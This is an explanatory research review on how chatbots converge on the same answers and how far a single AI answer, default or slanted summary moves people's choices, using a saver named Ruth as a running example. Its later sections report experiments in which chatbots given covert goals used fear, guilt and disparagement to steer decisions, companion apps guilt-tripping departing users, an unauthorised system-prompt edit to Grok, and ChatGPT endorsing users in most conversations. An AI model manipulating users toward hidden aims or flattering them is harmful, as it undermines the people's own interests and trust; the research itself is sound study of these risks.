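Developers could instead train a model to make all good replies about equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues try to do this by raising the reward of good replies that have a low probability in the reference model. They report more variety with no loss of quality.

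### The One-Word Census

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured how often different models give the same answer. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt eight times, with no system prompt and a requested temperature of 1. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers, though hundreds of trees would have been correct, and "hammer" had the same share among tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, the most common answer made up at least 80% of the total. The top answer's share was 58% in the median category and only 23% among virtues, where it was "honesty". When the prompt was simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

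Parikh scores each model by the average surprisal of its answers. An answer's surprisal is −log2 of its share among all the other models' answers. An answer that half the others gave scores 1 bit, one that a quarter gave scores 2 bits, and "oak" scores less than 0.1. Adding one to each count keeps the score finite for an answer no other model gave. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00 bits. Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30, though some of its unusual answers were wrong, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather.

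The most common word in a category usually isn't the one models give most often. "Potato" is more frequent in English text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had picked among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have averaged 12% of the total, but it averaged 63%. So counting how often each fund's name appears in the training text might be a poor way to predict which fund a model will recommend to Ruth.

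Parikh compared the models with people by using published psychology data in which people listed members of a category, and counting only the first item each person named. Across 20 shared categories, the top answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Only 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people, but it appeared only 3 times in 828 model answers. The clear exception was countries, because 66% of the respondents, who were American, named the United States. The comparison is rough because the respondents were undergraduates from about 2004 who were writing long lists. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would have widened the gap.

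Trying a second chatbot doesn't help much with questions like these. When a model didn't name "ketchup" as a condiment, it named "mustard" 91% of the time. Turning up the temperature doesn't reliably help either. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 services returned answers as varied as before, which suggests that they ignored the setting. Extended reasoning made the problem slightly worse. Of 25 models that let users switch it off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

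The test is narrow because naming a tree has no consequences and a one-word limit leaves no room for a second tree. The limit doesn't seem to cause the convergence, though, since "oak" still came first in 95% of the replies when Parikh removed the limit.

### Where in training the answers converge

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so Parikh could look for when convergence appears. Convergence increased most during supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, 23% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. The figure was 54% after supervised fine-tuning, 58% after preference training and 57% after a last round of reinforcement learning.

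Part of that first jump is an artefact, because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions. Parikh therefore also read the probabilities directly. The base model already ranked the favourite first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but moved more probability onto the favourite. The preference for oak seems to come largely from the raw text, and fine-tuning seems to strengthen it.

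This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of reward, which describes a later stage. But according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and that direct preference optimisation, a later stage which trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model, reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests why results differ. It follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through the same three stages. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning, possibly because its example replies came from only two teacher models. Instruct lost 38% at that stage, and its main collapse came during preference optimisation.

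How a model is trained therefore matters more than what the training stage is called. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers that structure a chat also make a model's replies less varied, even at high sampling temperatures.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

Longer answers are harder to compare than single words. Jiang and colleagues gathered about 26,000 real queries with many valid answers, chose 100, and collected 50 replies to each query from each of more than 70 models. They converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured similarity by how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average similarity among its replies was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to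 0.82. In their best-known example, they plotted 25 models' metaphors about time, which appeared to form two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the original replies and collected new ones from 15 more recent models. Their results contradicted the claim that the replies formed two clusters. In the original replies, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving, with the rest spread over dozens of other images. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The original replies about time still showed little variety, since a set in which nine in ten mention a river is even less varied than two equal clusters would be.

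Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with those for replies to unrelated prompts, which are near 0.1. Any two sensible replies to the same prompt will score higher, since they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the share in the stricter comparison. The revised text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated prompts only as a reference for the scale.

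Neither paper showed how similar people's answers would be. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 prompts in 13 languages that at least three people had answered and gave them to 23 open models. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated replies from one model, 0.750 between replies from different models, and 0.657 between different people's answers. Repeated replies from one model were also more alike than different people's answers on a measure that only counts shared strings of letters. Some of the gap may still reflect style more than ideas, because people differ in how they write as well as in what they think. Allowing for that, the original hivemind claim looks exaggerated but broadly right about the direction.

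### Asking for several answers

Jiang and colleagues found that their alternative sampling method barely reduced the repetition, and they argued for changes in training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one method shows little about the others, and they tried rewording the prompt. Five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, all raised the measured diversity of the replies. Among replies that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 by their measure, and that increase could be due to chance.

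Zhang and colleagues change the prompt to request five replies with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They argue that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response to a prompt, which is a stock joke when the prompt asks for one joke but a varied list when it asks for a range of jokes. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as an ordinary prompt. When they asked for the name of a US state, ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas, while the probabilities from verbalized sampling came close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text.

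In verbalized sampling, asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. Still, a model can describe variety that its replies don't show. In about nine in ten of the text experiments in *CogGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's explicit estimate of how people's responses would be distributed was closer to the truth than the spread of ten separate runs.

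So Ruth will probably learn more by asking once for five funds, with reasons, than by asking the same question five times. She should word the request carefully, because models can give a stock answer even when asked for something different. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

### What changes when the chatbot searches the web

Many chatbots now look things up before they reply. The system turns the question into one or more searches, retrieves some pages, selects material from them, and merges it into one text. An alternative answer can be lost at any of these steps.

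*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI search with ordinary Google results on 11,000 real queries. The hundred websites that GPT-4o-mini with search cited most often had a 25% overlap with the hundred most common in Google's results. The overlap was 68% for Google's own AI Overviews, the summaries above its links. Huang and colleagues then broke a sample of summaries into single facts and estimated how far each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages contributed about 5 percentage points more than the average cited source, while forums and social media contributed 22 points less and pages with a negative tone 14 points less. A summary could therefore cite a forum where people complain about a fund's charges and still leave out the complaints. But a low contribution doesn't prove bias, because a forum post may only repeat what a better page says.

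The summaries also sounded more certain. GPT-4o-mini used tentative words such as "perhaps" 40% less often when it could search than when it couldn't. AI Overviews used them 60% less often than GPT-4o-mini did without search, but that comparison is between different companies' models, so search may not be the only cause. The summaries include links that let readers check them, but Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research study in which people clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits.

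*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable picture of the range of topics and sources that AI systems cover. The study ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI systems, and the AI systems often covered about as many topics as the links did. Of the websites that AI Overviews used, 53% were missing from Google's top ten results and 27% from its top hundred, so a reader who never goes past the first page could learn something new from an Overview.

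The answers were unstable, though. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the queries two months later, AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages with the earlier run, compared with 45% for ordinary search. On questions that called for yes, no or neither, up to 27% of the answers changed within five minutes. This is compatible with the finding that models repeat themselves, because even a very repetitive model can reach a different conclusion from different pages. Someone who asks only once does not see that the model tends to repeat itself or that its answer can change.

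Merging sources into one answer matters most when the sources are people's experiences. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, submitted 10,000 questions three times each to Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on the forum site Reddit. The system favoured comments that were already prominent and written in a formal or directive style. It was less likely to include first-person accounts, and when it did, it removed much of their "I" and "my". Ruth may never see one saver's story of moving her pension and regretting it, or may see it only as a general tip about transfers.

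### When one answer is what people want

When a question has one right answer, a list of alternatives is unhelpful. Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI systems for 249 capitals. Four got every one right, and the fifth made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country Georgia. Answers to such questions should also be consistent, so that someone who checks the dose of a medicine twice gets the same number. Some loss of diversity in training is also an improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that reinforcement learning on school maths problems removed 37% of the base model's diversity in one case, as the model settled on the dominant correct method.

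Many questions have several good answers. About three quarters of the queries that Jiang and colleagues sorted were open-ended. But more than half of those asked for creative content, and a person who wants a birthday poem generally wants one poem and can ask for another if the first isn't right.

Reading alternatives also takes time, and Ruth probably turned to a chatbot because twelve funds were too many to compare. Picking one for her helps if several are equally good, but they may only look equal because the chatbot has so little information about her. The best one may depend on when she plans to retire, what other savings she has and how she would react to a bad year. A model that names the same fund to nearly everyone isn't using any of that information.

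## How far does a single answer move people?

If a chatbot names the same pension fund to nearly everyone who asks, it matters a lot how many of them choose it. Nobody seems to have tested this with pensions. But researchers have long measured the effect of defaults, which a single answer resembles, and they have tested single answers about elections, health and charity. Their results range from no detectable effect to shifts large enough to decide an election.

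### How strong are defaults?

The meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that each compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. Because the studies measured different outcomes, it converted the results to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

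Defaults had an average effect size of 0.68. In yes-or-no choices, uptake was on average 27 percentage points higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in. Results varied widely: of the 58 studies, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the opposite effect. A form with no default would probably produce uptake somewhere between the opt-in and opt-out levels, so the effect of a single default compared with no default is likely to be smaller than 27 points.

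The evidence on nudges in general is weaker. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. But journals are more likely to publish successes, so a meta-analysis of published studies will overestimate the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with models that estimate the size of this bias. The average fell to 0.04, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between a small effect and none. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. For financial decisions it fell to zero, with strong evidence against an average effect.

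Some of the distortion came from how Mertens and colleagues selected results. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, found that their meta-analysis included a trial of text messages reminding students to go to bed. The messages made no difference overall but appeared to help the 20 white students, and the meta-analysis counted only those 20.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a fair objection to the reanalysis, whose correction assumes that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If most nudges do almost nothing and a few work very well, the published results will look much as they would if journals had left many failed studies unpublished, and the models can't distinguish between these cases. The same models also estimate a wide spread of effects around the near-zero average, so some nudges probably do work. The average for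 financial nudges combines interventions as different as a reminder to save and automatic enrolment in a pension, so it doesn't describe the effect of either.

Replication Index also calculates the average effect among nudges that work in the intended direction, which is 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model. This average is less helpful because effects spread around zero would also include positive ones, and someone designing a new nudge doesn't know whether its effect will be positive. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses that looked for features of the successful cases and found none that held up.

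Publication bias matters much less when researchers can see every trial, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos obtained the full record of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two organisations that design nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that those nudges raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. A reasonable guess for the effect of an ordinary nudge is therefore 1.4 points. Defaults probably have larger effects. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data on defaults for publication bias, they found that, if anything, large effects were missing, although they advise caution because the results varied so much.

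### Does an answer work like a default?

Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three ways defaults may influence people. People may take the default as a recommendation (endorsement), accept it because changing it is a bother (ease), or feel that they already have it and would be giving something up (endowment). Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design triggered each of these responses. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment was stronger. Ease made no clear difference, possibly because it varied little between studies.

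Ruth's paragraph endorses a fund outright. It also saves her from comparing twelve funds, but she still has to fill in the form, and she doesn't yet feel that she owns the fund. On this account, the paragraph should influence her less than a fund her employer had already put her in. Its influence should also depend on how much she trusts its source. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

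The closest thing to a direct test is *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as the British government's nudge unit. The team gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of short problems designed to bring out familiar mistakes. One group had no help, a second could click to ask a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, a third was shown the chatbot's advice, and a fourth was shown a version of the chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers.

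In one problem, a club had made a payment it couldn't recover for a hotel meeting room and was then offered a better room elsewhere for free. People were more likely to stay with the hotel if the club had paid $300 than if it had paid $30. In another, a passenger had just missed a flight after taking the taxi route with the better record, and people chose which route to take next time. In a third, people saw an irrelevant number, either 100 or 50,000, before guessing how many babies are born in the United States each day. In the last, people chose between magazine subscriptions, which sometimes included a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together.

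| What BIT measured | No chatbot | Chatbot's advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people keeping the hotel after paying more | 29 points | 16 points |
| Extra people choosing the worse route after one bad trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Change in the typical guess caused by the irrelevant number | about 24,000 | about 2,000 |
| Fall in people choosing the cheap subscription when the decoy appeared | 10 points | 30 points |

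People followed the advice whether it was good or bad. In the first three problems, the chatbot mostly pointed them to the sensible answer. In the magazine problem, it tended to identify the decoy, explain how decoys push people towards the expensive bundle, and then recommend that bundle as the most logical choice.

Making the chatbot available on request had a much smaller effect. Neither this nor the version that only asked questions significantly reduced the mistake about the hotel or the one about the taxi route. So the effect seems to come from an answer that is already in front of people, which is roughly how a default works. But BIT describes the third group both as seeing the chatbot's first answer by default and as having to send it a message before they could go on. If they had to send a message, the arrangement was more forceful than a default.

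People were also more likely to drop out when shown the chatbot's advice. Only 70% of them finished, compared with 94% of those without the chatbot, perhaps because they had to wait for its replies. The people who stayed may have been more willing to listen to it than those who left. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink a great deal or even reverse under the worst assumptions about those who left.

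### Voters who had never heard of the candidates

The largest effects come from experiments on voting. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three, with a total of 1,736 Americans. In the third, 1,138 people read short, neutral biographies of Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2019, and said which of them they would vote for. They then chose questions from a list of ten, and an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa read out scripted answers. One group heard answers that favoured Morrison, another heard answers that favoured Shorten, and a control group heard a balanced selection. Then everyone said again whom they would vote for.

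Epstein and colleagues measure the result by "Vote Manipulation Power", the percentage rise in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate. If 50 people in 100 choose Morrison at first and 70 choose him afterwards, the rise is 40%, although only 20 people in 100 have changed sides. One question and answer produced a rise of 43.8%, four produced 59.5%, and six produced 65.8%. If voters had started evenly split, the favoured candidate would have ended with about 72 votes in 100 after one answer and 83 after six. In the control groups, the figures moved by about 7% at most.

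A percentage rise looks bigger than a change in vote share, and it can swing widely in small groups. In one condition, eight people noticed that the answers were slanted, and support for the favoured candidate among them rose by 300%, which means it went from one voter to four or from two to eight. Epstein and colleagues mark the figure as questionable. Participants also rated their preference on an 11-point scale, which is easier to compare with other research. These ratings shifted by 0.42 standard deviations after one answer and 1.04 after six.

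These figures are probably close to the largest effect that one short session can have. The participants knew almost nothing about either man, rating their familiarity on a scale from 1 to 10 at an average of 1.14 for Morrison and 1.05 for Shorten. They had no party loyalty to overcome, since Epstein and colleagues avoided subjects such as abortion. They had no other source to consult, and they lost nothing by choosing badly in an election that was over and in which they could not have voted. They also voted again straight away, before they could forget the answers or hear a counterargument.

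The answers also gave them a reason to switch. One answer said that Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. The other group got the same answer with the names reversed. An American who knew nothing else about the two men could reasonably prefer the one who supposedly wanted closer ties with the United States, even though the claims were invented. The experiment is therefore a better test of deception than of nudging, because it shows how readily people accept a statement they can't check.

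Prior knowledge appears to matter. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports an experiment from May 2016 in which undecided American voters looked up Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on an imitation of Google that put pages favouring one of them at the top. After one search, support for the favoured candidate rose by 14.3%. In 2022, similarly slanted results about two Australian politicians produced a rise of 44.1%. Participants rated their familiarity with Trump and Clinton at about 8 out of 10, and with the Australians at about 2. Unsurprisingly, people who had been hearing about Trump and Clinton for months were harder to sway, though the two experiments differed in other ways and both used lists of links rather than single answers.

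Ruth may be more like the voters judging Morrison and Shorten. She has strong views about her retirement but probably none about the difference between two index funds.

### Attitudes, intentions and real money

A search page with an AI summary at the top gives people one prominent answer and other results to compare it with. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested such pages on 2,004 American adults in April 2025. Each person saw a mock page of twelve results, in random order, about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Some people also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, either above the results or among them. The researchers had prompted GPT-4o to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries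 contained only information already on the page, so any effect came from selection and prominence.

A summary of the benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and a summary of the harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Each shift was about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. A shift of that size would leave someone with an average view more favourable, or less favourable, than about 60% of people who saw no summary.

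The summaries had less effect on what people said they would do. The summary of harms, for example, lowered their stated intention to drink raw milk by 0.21 standard deviations and shifted support for related policies by 0.23. The summary of benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top made little difference. The move strengthened the summary's effect on attitudes by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations but did not significantly change intentions or policy support.

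Xu and colleagues' results are surprisingly close to those of one of the voting experiments. In the second of three studies, Epstein and colleagues placed a box that named one Australian candidate as the better of the two above a balanced list of search results. Support for that candidate rose by 38.6%, which looks much larger than anything Xu and colleagues found, but the shift on the 11-point scale was 0.26 standard deviations. This figure is not strictly comparable with Xu and colleagues' because one compares the same people before and after and the other compares separate groups. Still, the two suggest that a slanted answer with other sources visible below it moves opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The one spoken answer, with nothing below it, moved opinion by 0.42 standard deviations.

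The participants in Xu and colleagues' trial could not click on the results, and half of them finished the whole study in about four and a half minutes. Someone deciding about a pension can take longer, and time may weaken the effect. Across the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, an ordinary default had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer.

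Maier, who also led the reanalysis of nudging, worked with a different group on *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). In this experiment, participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided alone.

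People who talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. People rated ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than human advice (5.0 out of 7 against 3.5) and thought ChatGPT more rational and more trustworthy, so advice that people find convincing evidently doesn't always change what they do.

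This result is evidence against assuming that fluent advice controls people, but it does not show that a single answer has no effect on spending. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the size that Xu and colleagues found for attitudes. The results are compatible with ChatGPT lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1.

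ChatGPT was not pushing people in any particular direction. Maier, Wong and colleagues gave it no goal beyond discussing the decision, and people who received advice had already stated how much they planned to give. ChatGPT endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in each of 20 attempts, so in conversation it apparently adapted to the person it was talking to.

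An adviser that mostly agrees with people won't change most of their minds, but its answers can still matter. The reassuring reply, for example, left Ruth in an expensive fund that a good adviser would have talked her out of. An experiment that compared her choice before and after the reply would record no change.

The donation experiment also differed from the voting experiments because most adults already have some idea of how generous they want to be, while few Americans have a view on Bill Shorten. According to research reviewed in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether it points to something the person already wanted. The BIT trial partly fits this pattern. Showing people the chatbot's advice had large effects on their guesses about birth rates, which they had little information to base on, but no significant effect on whether they thought it right to sacrifice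 one person to save five.

### What repetition adds

People who use a chatbot every day may hear the same slant many times. In the Alexa experiment of 2022, six slanted answers had more effect than one, but 40.7% of people noticed the slant after six answers, compared with 4.9% after one. When Epstein and colleagues made the second of the six answers favour the other candidate, only 7.1% noticed, and support for the candidate favoured by the other five still rose by 50.0%.

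Epstein and colleagues studied repetition more directly in 2025. With an imitation of Alexa, support for the favoured candidate rose by 72.1% after the first exposure to slanted replies, 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third. If voters start evenly split, a rise of 100% means that they all chose the favoured candidate. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments with one exposure may have underestimated the effect in real life.

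That is possible, but repetition inside one experiment is different from repetition over months. In the Google experiment, people had to say whom they would vote for after each search, so they may have worked out what the researchers expected. Between conversations with a chatbot, people read the news, argue with relatives and forget things. Repetition had a much smaller effect in the searches about Trump and Clinton, where the rise in support grew from 14.3% after one search to 22.6% after three. BIT found no sign that its chatbot's influence lasted even a few minutes. When people tried new versions of the meeting-room and magazine problems without the chatbot, those who had seen its advice earlier did no better or worse than anyone else.

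Estimates for whole elections need the same caution. Epstein and colleagues calculate that single answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in an American presidential election with 150 million voters. They assume that 10% of voters are undecided and rely on computers for answers, that every system favours the same candidate, and that undecided voters respond to an American candidate as the study's participants responded to an Australian one. The Trump and Clinton experiment gives good reason to doubt the last assumption.

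Ruth may ask about a pension fund only once, but the same model recommends the same fund to everyone starting a job. Even if its recommendation raised the share of people choosing that fund by only 1.4 percentage points, the average effect in the government trials, 14,000 of every million savers who asked would end up in a fund they would not otherwise have chosen.

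## How are models steered on purpose, and does it work?

In the paid fund example, the operator sent every customer to an expensive fund with a single sentence in the system prompt. Others can also build their own aims into a model, including the company that trains it, advertisers who pay for a place in its replies, and governments that set conditions for offering it to the public. Several experiments have measured how people's choices change when a model has been given such an aim.

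### Where someone can build in an aim

Developers usually reward a model for replies that raters find helpful, but they can reward anything they can measure, including how long people stay. In 2023, researchers at Chai, which runs companion chatbots, described training a separate model to predict which replies would keep users chatting, then discarding candidate replies that scored badly. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

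Researchers at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps often responded to a goodbye by appealing to guilt or hinting that the user would miss something, to keep them from leaving. Designers call such tricks dark patterns, a term first used for websites with hidden opt-outs and confusing menus. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to conversation. Its five categories cover shaping what users believe, prolonging use, steering decisions, drawing out personal data, and obscuring where an answer came from. The categories include unintended behaviour because outsiders often can't tell what a company intended.

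Advertisers can pay for a place in the reply or beside it. Microsoft was labelling adverts in its chatbot by 2023. Shi and colleagues cite reports of a search chatbot that offered "sponsored follow-up questions" for users to click. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would label the adverts, keep them separate from the answer and not let them influence it.

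That last promise matters most to Ruth. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) treat labelling adverts as the easy problem and a slant inside the answer as the hard one. Their example is OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer, which was meant to direct people who ask ChatGPT for news to Axel Springer's outlets. Readers may get better news as a result, but they may also see less from other publishers.

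An operator can change a system prompt in minutes, and the change can reach every user at once. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. People noticed because the replies were off topic. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

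Governments can openly require a slant. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The American order is narrower because it covers only what agencies buy, but a company that sells to both agencies and the public may prefer to train one model that meets the government's standards.

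Developers have their own rules against manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lets operators restrict what Claude does, but not use it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. Such rules are easiest to apply to crude tactics. A bank's chatbot may reasonably mention the bank's own funds first, but it is much harder to say how much it must then tell Ruth about cheaper ones.

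### Google DeepMind's test of a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each person considered a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements. The researchers invented the funds and supplements. Participants gave their starting view on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more in one of three ways:

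- **Cards.** They turned over six static cards that together favoured one side.
- **Hidden goal.** They exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive them.
- **Hidden goal and tactics.** They talked to a model with the same kind of goal and an instruction to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt.

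The financial task resembles Ruth's decision. British and American participants divided an imaginary £1,000 or $1,000 between a fund that tracked the world's 500 largest companies and a riskier one that invested in robotics, AI and space exploration. They could then keep a real bonus or stake it on the strategy they had chosen.

The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts. "Switched" covers people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model. "Became firmer" covers those who began neutral or on the same side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

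| | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Became firmer about a fund | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Became firmer on a policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Became firmer about a supplement | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The conversations had their largest effect on investment. They had a smaller effect on what people did with money. Of those who read the cards, 52% staked some of their bonus, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to the two versions of the model. On policy, 34% of card readers were willing to sign a petition, compared with about 40% of those who talked to the model. The conversations had no clear effect on donations or spending on supplements.

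On health, the model with only a hidden goal did worse than the cards. People who were neutral or already leaned its way were less likely to become firmer after talking to it. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model dull on health. Participants rated its knowledge of the subject at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance, and found it more repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements. The financial result is weaker evidence of the model's persuasiveness because part of its advantage there comes from cards that made few people firmer.

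In the policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. The most common tactics were fear, guilt and disparaging other groups. These rates are approximate, because the judge was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. The gap between the two versions is still wide, but surprisingly, it made no detectable difference to any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes, two of them in health.

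Some tactics may backfire. Users changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a user was already resisting persuasion.

Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up or pay, but less likely to become firmer in their views. A company that tests its chatbot in only one country could therefore miss problems in another.

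The main weakness of the design is that the cards were slanted too, and nobody talked to a neutral chatbot. The study therefore shows what a slanted conversation adds to slanted cards, but it can't separate the effect of the hidden goal from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. Participants don't seem to have found the chatbot especially one-sided. Those who discussed funds rated it about 3.5 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective view.

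### Do hidden goals need psychological tricks?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, did include a neutral chatbot. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful financial option might be a product that was excessive for the person's needs. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again. The neutral chatbot tried to help, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological strategies for reaching it.

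In the financial cases, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional cases, the rates were 42.3% with the hidden goal alone, 41.5% with the strategies added and 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. Adding the strategies therefore did not increase the number of harmful decisions, though it did shift people's ratings further in the financial cases.

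The strategies also made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial cases, 29% of participants whose chatbot had the strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden goal. Shi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research on website design, where subtle dark patterns more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

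The gap between the neutral and manipulative chatbots includes both the harm of talking sensible people into foolish choices and the loss of good advice. After talking to the neutral chatbot, people moved to the best option in about 30% of cases, and those who got a manipulative chatbot missed out on that help. This is a real loss for someone like Ruth, who came for advice, but it isn't the same as being talked into a bad choice.

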